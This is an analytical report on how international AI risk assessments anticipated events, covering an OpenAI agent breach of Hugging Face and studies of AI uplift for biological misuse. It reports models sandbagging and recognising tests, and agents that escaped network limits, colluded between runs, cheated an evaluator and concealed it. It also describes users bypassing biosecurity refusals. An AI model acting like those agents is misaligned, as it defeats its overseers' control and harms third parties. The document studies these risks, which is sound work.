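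The tests themselves have become less informative. A model may have seen the answers during training, in which case a high score is weak evidence of how it would handle new questions. Many tests are now so easy that leading models of differing ability all score near the top. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A reassuring result on such a test could therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test.

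The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists some partial remedies. Testers can give a model realistic tasks instead of quiz questions, although such tests cost more to build. Researchers can look inside a model for signs of dishonesty, but companies seldom give outsiders the access this requires for closed models. Developers and regulators can also monitor systems after release and collect incident reports, but this does not address problems that start before release, as the breach at Hugging Face soon showed.

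### What the reports warned about, and what followed

The successive reports became more worried about both cyberattacks and loss of control.

| Report | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, May 2024 | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated attacks | Current systems lack the necessary abilities; experts disagree about future ones |
| Safety Report, January 2025 | AI can do tasks of low and medium difficulty; state-backed groups are exploring its use | Current systems still lack the abilities, but have made modest progress towards them |
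| Safety Report, February 2026 | Growing evidence that attackers use AI in real operations | Current systems still lack the abilities, but models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them |
| UN AI Panel, July 2026 | AI has found serious software flaws that people had missed for decades | Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems |

The warning about cyberattacks held up well. In November 2025, ten months after the first full report, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a state-backed group had used its model to do most of the work in a spying campaign. The January 2025 report had also correctly identified the kind of attacker. Ten months is a useful lead time for a company improving its defences.

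The report did not say how quickly AI would improve at these tasks. On CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs that month with the help of such models, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The UN panel described these developments in July, after they had happened. Two years earlier, the interim Safety Report had found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated work of this kind.

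That finding was correct, because there was little such evidence in May 2024. But a busy reader could easily take "no evidence yet" to mean "no danger soon", and the interim report gave no date or probability to correct that impression. The 2026 edition has a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030, which no outcome could prove wrong. The forecasts they commissioned are more useful because they can be proved wrong, even if some turn out to be inaccurate.

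The reports were more specific about deceptive behaviour. The 2025 report discussed early laboratory evidence of models misleading the people overseeing them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed a problem with testing as one of seven key developments of the past year. Models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Within three months, OpenAI's agents had begun to do this on a large scale.

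The assessment, however, described a different consequence, that dangerous abilities could go undetected before a model's release. It treated the risk of testing mainly as the chance that a test might give a wrong result, whereas at OpenAI the harm began during the test itself.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000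 messages and files in the period investigators examined.

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* records that Hugging Face reported the intrusion in mid-July and that OpenAI confirmed five days later, on 21 July, that its agents were responsible. The UN panel had published its July report about two weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that some of the agents had operated undetected for weeks. The panel was therefore warning governments about loss of control while an example was under way, and nothing in its report suggests that its members knew.

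The panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The brief relied on what the two companies had released, wider research, and an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long identified three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people want), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

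The panel gives both a reassuring and a worrying reading of the incident. The reassuring reading is that OpenAI overlooked basic security, which it can fix. Passages of the brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* describe failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response. The worrying reading is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal having done so. Making a system more capable usually reduces ordinary mistakes, but it also makes a system that is pursuing the wrong goal better at reaching it.

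The evidence supports part of each reading. Better isolation would probably have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but the security failures do not explain why the agents tried to cheat or hid what they had done. Developers can repair a network without changing that behaviour, and a more capable agent may find a way through the repaired network. However, a single incident in a cybersecurity evaluation, where developers deliberately train and test agents on breaking into systems, is weaker evidence of how agents would behave in ordinary office work.

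Earlier reports had described each of the three conditions. The February report covered models that exploit loopholes in tests, and both it and the UN panel's July report covered growing skill at cyberattacks. In July the panel also pointed out that agents working together could collude, and that tests of a single agent would miss this. The closest match came from Bengio, speaking at a summit in India. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a session on 20 February, roughly three months before the breach began, in which he was asked what had changed since the previous year's report. He pointed to agents that run for long periods, hold credentials, use the internet and interact with one another, all of which reduce human oversight.

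This is a good record, but long reports about AI risk list so many dangers that they will mention the elements of almost any accident. Bengio's remark is stronger evidence of foresight because he singled out one combination from a long list, but he named a kind of system, not an event. A security manager who heard him would have had a reason to check how agents were isolated, but no particular reason to check the evaluation systems first.

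Whether the Safety Report was right about loss of control depends on how the term is defined. The report uses it for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. People did stop OpenAI's agents, so on that definition the report's February judgement that current systems lacked the necessary abilities still held after the summer. The judgement is much harder to defend on the UN panel's broader definition, because for some weeks nobody at OpenAI was reliably directing or constraining the agents. Future reports should keep one definition so that readers can tell whether the danger has grown or the term has widened.

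The February report lists OpenAI and Hugging Face among the companies that reviewed it before publication, so its warnings had reached both. The warning about loopholes in tests did not prevent the breach, though nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it led to any precautions.

The response was much larger after the breach. Members of the US Congress asked questions, AI companies made a joint pledge, and two other developers disclosed incidents of their own, according to 80,000 Hours. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that on the day the brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and called for governments to explore a new international institution. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had led the effort. Because of this timing, the declaration is better evidence of the breach's influence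 than of the panel's.

The brief may matter more for what it adds about reporting AI failures. These can cross company and national borders, and the panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle this problem and presented their approaches as options, but recommended none. The panel also declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. That was probably wise given how little evidence there is, but it leaves governments without an estimate to plan around.

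### How quickly a report goes out of date

The July report cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubles every four to seven months. If two reports are twelve months apart, that length would grow between them by a factor of about 3.3 at the slower rate (2^(12/7)) and 8 at the faster rate (2^(12/4)).

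| Interval | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the time the UN panel had to write) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 months (July 2026 to the next UN report) | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |

Suppose a report describes agents that can do a two-hour task. When the next annual report appears, agents could be doing tasks that take about 6.5 to 16 hours. An official who consults the first report six months after it appears is relying on a figure that is too low by a factor of about two or three.

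The Safety Report's figures fit this fairly well. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up slightly more than threefold from under ten minutes a year earlier.

Task length is a narrow measure, however, because it comes from software work, where a computer can often check the result. Progress elsewhere may be slower. Danger also does not rise in proportion to task length. An agent that can do tasks eight times as long could be much more dangerous if it crosses a threshold, such as being able to complete an entire cyberattack alone, or hardly more dangerous if safeguards improve too.

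*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains that the Safety Report added shorter Key Updates because the field moves too fast for one annual report. The first came out in October 2025 and the second, on safeguards, in November. The UN panel can issue thematic briefs between its annual reports for the same purpose. The length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, so either body would have to publish at least that often to avoid more than one doubling between publications.

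Publishing faster leaves less time for review. The panel released its September brief as an "advance unedited version" and plans to post corrected versions at the same address. This is a sensible compromise for an urgent subject, provided readers can see what has changed. Reviewers of a short update can also concentrate on what is new if the settled background is left to the annual report.

More frequent reports would not have given warning of the Hugging Face breach. The July 2026 report missed it, and a brief published in June would have missed it too, because the people who could have told the panel had not yet noticed or disclosed it. Faster publication helps with trends that anyone can follow from public tests, but for incidents inside companies the delay before disclosure matters more, and the panel cannot shorten it.

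### The comparison with the climate panel

People often describe the UN AI Panel as the AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The two do the same kind of work but differ in who approves the text. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, but delegates from its 195 member governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must agree on the wording. No government approves the AI panel's findings, and the UN does not review them.

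Government approval gives the IPCC much of its authority. A country that has accepted a sentence about the causes of warming cannot easily reject it in treaty negotiations a few months later. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common starting point for the climate convention they signed in 1992. The AI panel has less of this authority, because 117 governments voted for its members but none has accepted its conclusions. The United States can ignore the July report without contradicting anything it has agreed to.

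In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) argues for building scientific consensus across borders. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. Agreement on what to measure would help even governments that want different rules. Finlay also cites the UN's aviation agency, founded in 1944, under which flying became far safer. However, that agency sets standards for national regulators to apply, so its success is weak evidence of what a panel can achieve by publishing assessments.

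Critics of the IPCC say that the need for agreement makes it slow and cautious. Its full assessments have come out every five to nine years. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". A well-known example is the 2007 report's projection that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out a possible acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, because scientists could not agree on how to estimate it. The next report gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres. The 2007 report also erred in the other direction, with a badly sourced claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

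A six-year assessment cycle like the IPCC's would be too slow for AI. Even at the slower doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow more than a thousandfold over that period, if the trend lasted that long. The AI panel avoided this kind of delay by doing without government approval.

It also seems to have avoided the worst of the caution. Its 40 members come from countries with very different interests, including China, Russia, Iran and the United States, yet they agreed to write that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They openly reported conflicting evidence, such as a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect.

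Broad agreement may have made the July report vague. Forty people can easily agree that something "may" happen, because the word covers a 1% chance as well as a 60% chance. The IPCC dealt with this by defining such terms numerically, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The AI assessments would be easier to use, and to score for accuracy later, if they did the same for a few of their most important claims. Where members could not agree on a probability, they could publish the range of their answers.

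The AI panel also has less settled knowledge to agree on than climate scientists do. They can compare their models with more than a century of temperature records, and the physics does not change between reports. The AI panel assesses products that companies replace every few months, using evidence that the companies largely control. It may therefore be most useful when it points out what nobody has measured. The July report does this in a chapter on gaps, which include the effect of AI on the wider economy, whether existing rules work, and how much AI helps people misuse biology.

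### What the Global Dialogue did with the report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its *Preliminary Report* in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July 2026. On its web page for the report, the panel says its central warning is that the gap between AI's capabilities and current safeguards is growing. Governments had less than a week to study the published report before the meeting.

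The meeting ended with a call for an inclusive, beneficial and collaborative system of global AI governance, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Participants asked to move from abstract ethics to practical measures. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke about access for the billions of people who do not yet benefit from AI and about protecting children from manipulation. Xinhua mentions no decision based on the panel's findings.

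The first meeting could do little more than hear the warning and discuss it. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the co-chairs of each Dialogue write a summary, and only the co-chairs of the second will hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Two days a year is also very little time for a subject that includes safety, human rights, open-source software and help for poorer countries.

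The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel itself found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, so a government with no influence over how OpenAI tests its agents may reasonably care more about training its own specialists. But this means that the panel's central warning is addressed to governments that mainly want help with capacity-building from the meeting.

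Nine days after the Dialogue closed, Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The governments will next meet in this format in New York in May 2027, when the panel is due to present its next annual report. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review of the UN's digital agreement, in the session that begins in September 2027.

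## AI and biological misuse: who warned and who held the evidence

The UN AI Panel listed malicious use of biology and chemistry among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. By then, scientists had been warning for nearly five years that AI might help people make biological or chemical weapons. AI companies hold much of the evidence that could show whether those scientists were right. The companies run many of the tests, see how people use their models and decide what to publish. As far as the public record shows, international bodies have usually learned the results at the same time as the public.

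### Warnings from 2021 to 2026

One of the first detailed warnings came out of Convergence, a three-day conference where scientists and disarmament experts discuss which new developments might matter to the biological and chemical weapons treaties. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, hosts it every two years. For the 2021 meeting, the organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, to talk about how people might misuse its kind of AI.

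The company's scientists had never considered the question. They tested it on a computer, and within hours their software had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical warfare agents. They did not make any of the molecules. Fabio Urbina, one of the scientists, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the experience felt "a little surreal" because the output looked so much like the company's ordinary work. Urbina and three colleagues published a short paper about it in March 2022. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a wake-up call for the industry.

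The Spiez organisers found this risk by asking people who had the software and could test the answer. A panel that votes on a list of topics, like those in the bioengineering scans, would probably have raised only a general concern about AI and chemistry.

Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear unreasonable and remarked that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. This is a good objection if the concern is terrorists, who could choose a known poison and would still have to make and deliver it. It is weaker if the concern is a government trying to evade inspectors, who rely partly on lists of known chemicals.

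The next major warning, about biology, came from Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They asked for safeguards inside AI models, stronger checks when someone turns a digital design into physical material, and an international forum on AI and biology. These were among six steps that NTI urged on governments, according to Harley (2023) in *Nuclear Threat Initiative says urgent steps needed to manage AI dangers*. NTI released the report in London to coincide with the Bletchley summit. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that experts disagreed about how large the risk was and which tools posed most of it. NTI later set up the forum itself.

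From 2024 the international assessments of AI took up the subject.

| Date | Who | Judgement on AI and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim International AI Safety Report | No strong evidence that AI helps people more than the internet does |
| January 2025 | First full Safety Report | New models can write technical plans that surpass those of experts with PhDs, but their practical value to beginners is uncertain |
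| From May 2025 | Anthropic, then OpenAI and Google | They can no longer rule out that their models would help beginners, so they add safeguards |
| February 2026 | Second full Safety Report | Several companies have added safeguards for this reason |
| July 2026 | UN AI Panel | AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood" |

Before the companies' announcements in 2025, experts had asked whether there was evidence that AI helped people develop biological weapons, whereas the companies asked whether they could show that it did not. When they couldn't, they added safeguards. The main one was a set of classifiers, separate AI filters that screen people's exchanges with a model and block those that appear to concern biological weapons.

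It is hard to credit the earlier warnings with these safeguards. In September 2023, a month before NTI's report, Anthropic had published its policy of adding protections as its models became more capable. When the companies explained their decisions in 2025, they cited their own tests. The Safety Report then reported those decisions to governments. Bengio and colleagues also pointed to how little had changed among biological AI tools, reporting that only 3% of 375 had any safeguards.

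Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack in which AI made a decisive difference, so none of these warnings has yet been confirmed or shown to be a false alarm. For now, the best evidence comes from studies of uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something compared with existing resources such as a search engine.

### The laboratory trial with beginners

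The Active Site trial of 153 beginners is the largest public study of this kind in a physical laboratory, and its result surprised most forecasters. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited participants around Boston, most of them undergraduates. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had all known AI tools blocked.

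The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Staff taught them laboratory safety and how to use AI, but told them only the goal of each task. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure of success, completion of the three core tasks, before the trial began.

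Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Its members also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.7, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

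Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. On the cell-growing task, participants who used AI most did no better than those who used it least.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial could not reliably detect moderate effects. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but little evidence either way about a moderate one.

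Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real attacker would find it. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately without joining the steps into one process. Other features may have made AI look less useful than it could be. The trial lasted only eight weeks, and many participants never showed the AI a picture of their work. A determined group could use better models and practise for longer.

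The trial is also the closest thing to a direct test of the companies' decision in 2025. Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards with the Claude 4 models in May, and a month later the participants began using models from that generation with the safety classifiers switched off. For beginners doing this kind of work, the safeguards probably came before the models were very dangerous. Precautions should come early if models keep improving, but a company that cites its safeguards as proof of its product's power may be exaggerating.

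Evidence like this is expensive and slow to produce. METR (2026) puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and the results came out six months after the last session. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The board assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design, and registering the main measure in advance made it difficult to reshape the result afterwards. But a finding that AI gave no significant help suits the industry, so it would be better if governments paid for the next trial.

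### Computer-based tests and newer models

Beginners gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9) across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Experts with only the internet had also taken four of the sets, and the beginners with AI beat them on three. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

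AI models often did better alone than with a beginner using them. The non-profit SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, specialists scored 22% on average, beginners with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% without a human. Beginners evidently asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Some of the gap between 28% and 61% could close as people get used to AI, even if the models stop improving.

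Many people attributed the difference between the computer tests and the laboratory trial to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to write down. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial, suggests that this is only part of the explanation. It examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Part of that task, choosing pieces of DNA and a way to join them, requires no manual skill.

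The laboratory work was probably less of an obstacle than it first appeared. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 41%. The true rate for an average beginner may be lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

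The models caused some of the wrong choices. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, told the Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Better advice would remove one obstacle, but the trial would have to be repeated to find out how many more people would then finish.

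The newest company tests do not answer that question, because they test models without a beginner at the bench. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI asked its model to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and another in which the model ran part of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that involve interpreting messy laboratory data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor but still has weaknesses. Beginners in the 2025 trial needed help interpreting failed experiments, among other things, so progress on that skill is still relevant.

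Trained biologists may gain more from AI than beginners do. In a trial that Anthropic described in its 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs made plans on paper for a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although the assessors did not consider any of the plans fully workable. There are far fewer experts than beginners, but experts already have the skills that most participants in the Active Site trial lacked.

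### Viruses designed by AI

The Safety Reports and the uplift trials mostly concern AI as an adviser. Biological AI tools create a different risk, because they can propose things that do not exist in nature. In August 2026 *Science* published a study by researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, who used the Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli*. The researchers called them the first complete, functional genomes that generative AI had helped to compose.

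These viruses cannot infect people, and doctors might one day use similar ones against antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Specialists picked the candidates and tested them in a laboratory, and most of the roughly 300 designs failed. They also started from one of the smallest and best understood viruses, so the result does not show that AI could design a virus that causes disease in people. Evo's developers had restricted its training data to make that harder.

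The study still went beyond what the scientists at the mock BWC review in Trieste in February 2024 thought such tools could do. The Stanford and Arc team did not post its first results publicly until September 2025, nineteen months later.

### How near the danger is

Those who think the danger is near argue that laboratory inexperience gives little protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) points out that tacit knowledge includes skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Handling liquids accurately or keeping a sample sterile takes days or weeks to learn, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has written about takes years. The paper argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take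 part in iGEM, a competition to engineer living systems.

In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to the Hindustan Times. The same month, two scientists at RAND, an American think tank, showed that models on the market could help with one of the hardest stages of reconstructing a dangerous virus.

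Others stress how much can go wrong in turning a protocol into a weapon. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. His view fits the record of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which in the 1990s had money, trained scientists and several years to work on biological weapons. Its attempts to use them are not known to have killed anyone, though it did kill people with a chemical weapon. Some of its failures with biological weapons, however, came from elementary mistakes, which a competent adviser might have caught.

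The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells without a teacher, which supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But only 9 of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even with a free laboratory and a harmless virus, so basic skills were not enough for most people. A security official would worry more about the nine who finished than about the average participant, because an attack needs only one capable person or group. That person or group would also need the intention, the materials and a way to cause harm, none of which the trial measured.

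Public evidence suggests that AI from mid-2025 did not enable many beginners to make a virus. It is much less clear what AI from late 2026 could do, particularly for someone with some training. Model errors partly explain the earlier result, and newer models make fewer of them. Hurdles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials, have changed less, so they are a good place for governments to add protection.

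The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July that studies showed AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold", which went a little further than the laboratory evidence allowed. The computer-based studies support the claim, but the one large laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main measure. The panel also judged that the extent of the risk is poorly understood, which was fair.

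### The gap between mandates

That judgement concerned only "non-State actors", such as terrorists and criminals. The panel's mandate excludes military matters, so it may ask whether AI would help a cult make a pathogen, but not whether AI would help a government's weapons programme. Yet governments have run by far the largest programmes.

The BWC covers both, but it still has no scientific body to study the question. The OPCW's advisory board, which deals with chemical weapons, has already studied AI and can consider what governments might do with it. Its remit includes toxins, the poisons that living things produce, but not viruses or bacteria.

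The International AI Safety Report could cover state programmes, but no treaty backs it, and nobody has to give Bengio's team secret information or respond to its findings.

A case from 2026 shows why the division between those who warned and those who held the evidence is awkward. In May, Anthropic's filters flagged a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that the user was affiliated with a military research institute and tried to get around the refusal by reaching less restricted models through connections that disguised the user's location.

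The work may have been defensive, because armies study such viruses to protect their soldiers. Determining whether it was would require knowledge of the institute, the science and the treaty. The UN AI Panel would first have to determine whether the case was military and therefore outside its mandate. Any BWC member that wanted to raise the case would need to know which country was involved, but Anthropic did not name the country publicly.

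### Who learns first

Anthropic disclosed the chikungunya case on 10 September 2026 along with four others, including work on bird flu, the group of viruses that causes smallpox, and venom toxins. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the people involved were working scientists. In one 30-day period, the company found about 35 distinct research efforts that might be concerning, but it could not tell whether any were meant to cause harm.

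In the same report, Anthropic wrote that AI providers would keep gaining a view of real-world threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". That is probably true, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can see a suspicious project while someone is still planning it, long before an inspector could find a laboratory. According to Leong, Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities, AI safety organisations and industry partners, a list that includes no international body. The cases ran from late 2025 to mid-2026, so the public learned of some of them many months later.

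A company's view of misuse has large blind spots. It cannot see what people do with models they download and run on their own computers, and its filters catch only what they recognise. The filters can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an eleven-month lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, on platforms where contractors rate the models' answers.

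Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters, a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and alert logging on these platforms. About 50,000 contractors used the platforms, and many of the firms that recruited them did not check the contractors well enough to stop even an unsophisticated bad actor.

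After discovering the problem, Anthropic had another of its models search the 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from the company's own staff. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from exercises in which testers tried to get dangerous answers. People read those 62 and found no clearly malicious use, only a handful of conversations on subjects that might have both good and harmful purposes. This is reassuring, although the model could have missed some exchanges.

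In February 2026, Anthropic publicly rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low, unaware that its filters had been off on these platforms for about nine months. In August it raised the rating to low but not negligible, and said that other undiscovered problems of this kind now seemed more likely. An international panel that relied on the February rating for early warning would have repeated the mistake and had no way to discover it.

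Outside reviewers can check some of what companies write. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is redacted, but SecureBio reviewed the full text. SecureBio's review gives readers more reason to trust the report's conclusions, but they cannot see all the evidence behind either the report or the review. METR likewise saw internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

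Both reviewers are American non-profits working with the company's permission. Even if their judgements are right, a government in Africa or Asia has to trust a reviewer it did not choose, assessing evidence it cannot see. The pool of independent experts is also small. Zhang, who worked at the data company Scale AI when the study of computer-based tasks came out, joined OpenAI in June 2026, according to the Hindustan Times.

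Governments do not have equal access either. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the algorithms that protect data on the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and the US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish the methods. A discovery about biology might well follow the same route, from a company to the US government, then to close allies, then to everyone else.

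Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the details of a dangerous result could cause the harm the warning was supposed to prevent, and telling almost 200 governments is not very different from publishing. But a company can use the same argument to withhold results that are merely embarrassing or commercially valuable, and outsiders usually cannot tell which it is doing. Companies could reduce the problem by giving international panels the conclusions, the type of test and the degree of confidence, without the dangerous details.

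Britain is trying to get better access to the evidence. In 2026 it set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind in the world. The lab will use AI to help find medicines and vaccines, and will work to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The lab should give British officials much better access to the models, but they may find it awkward to criticise companies that supply up to two-thirds of the money.

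### A weakness in DNA screening

In one case, researchers found a weakness in DNA screening, and companies fixed most of it before the public heard about it. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous genes. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft began testing whether AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that the software would not recognise. The tools produced such designs on a computer, but the researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

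Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues handled the discovery as security researchers handle a software flaw. They told the US government and the developers of the screening tools in confidence, and worked with the developers on updates. They published the study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in *Science* in October 2025. By then, the updated software caught on average about 97% of the altered sequences that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function, but the rest could still get through.

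This is one of the best examples of early warning in the field. The warning was specific, and its recipients could act on it and did so before any known attack. Acting on it was easier because a few developers supply much of the screening software and had no commercial reason to resist a better product. The researchers also supplied a remedy, which the Spiez paper and the NTI report could not do for the much wider problems they described.

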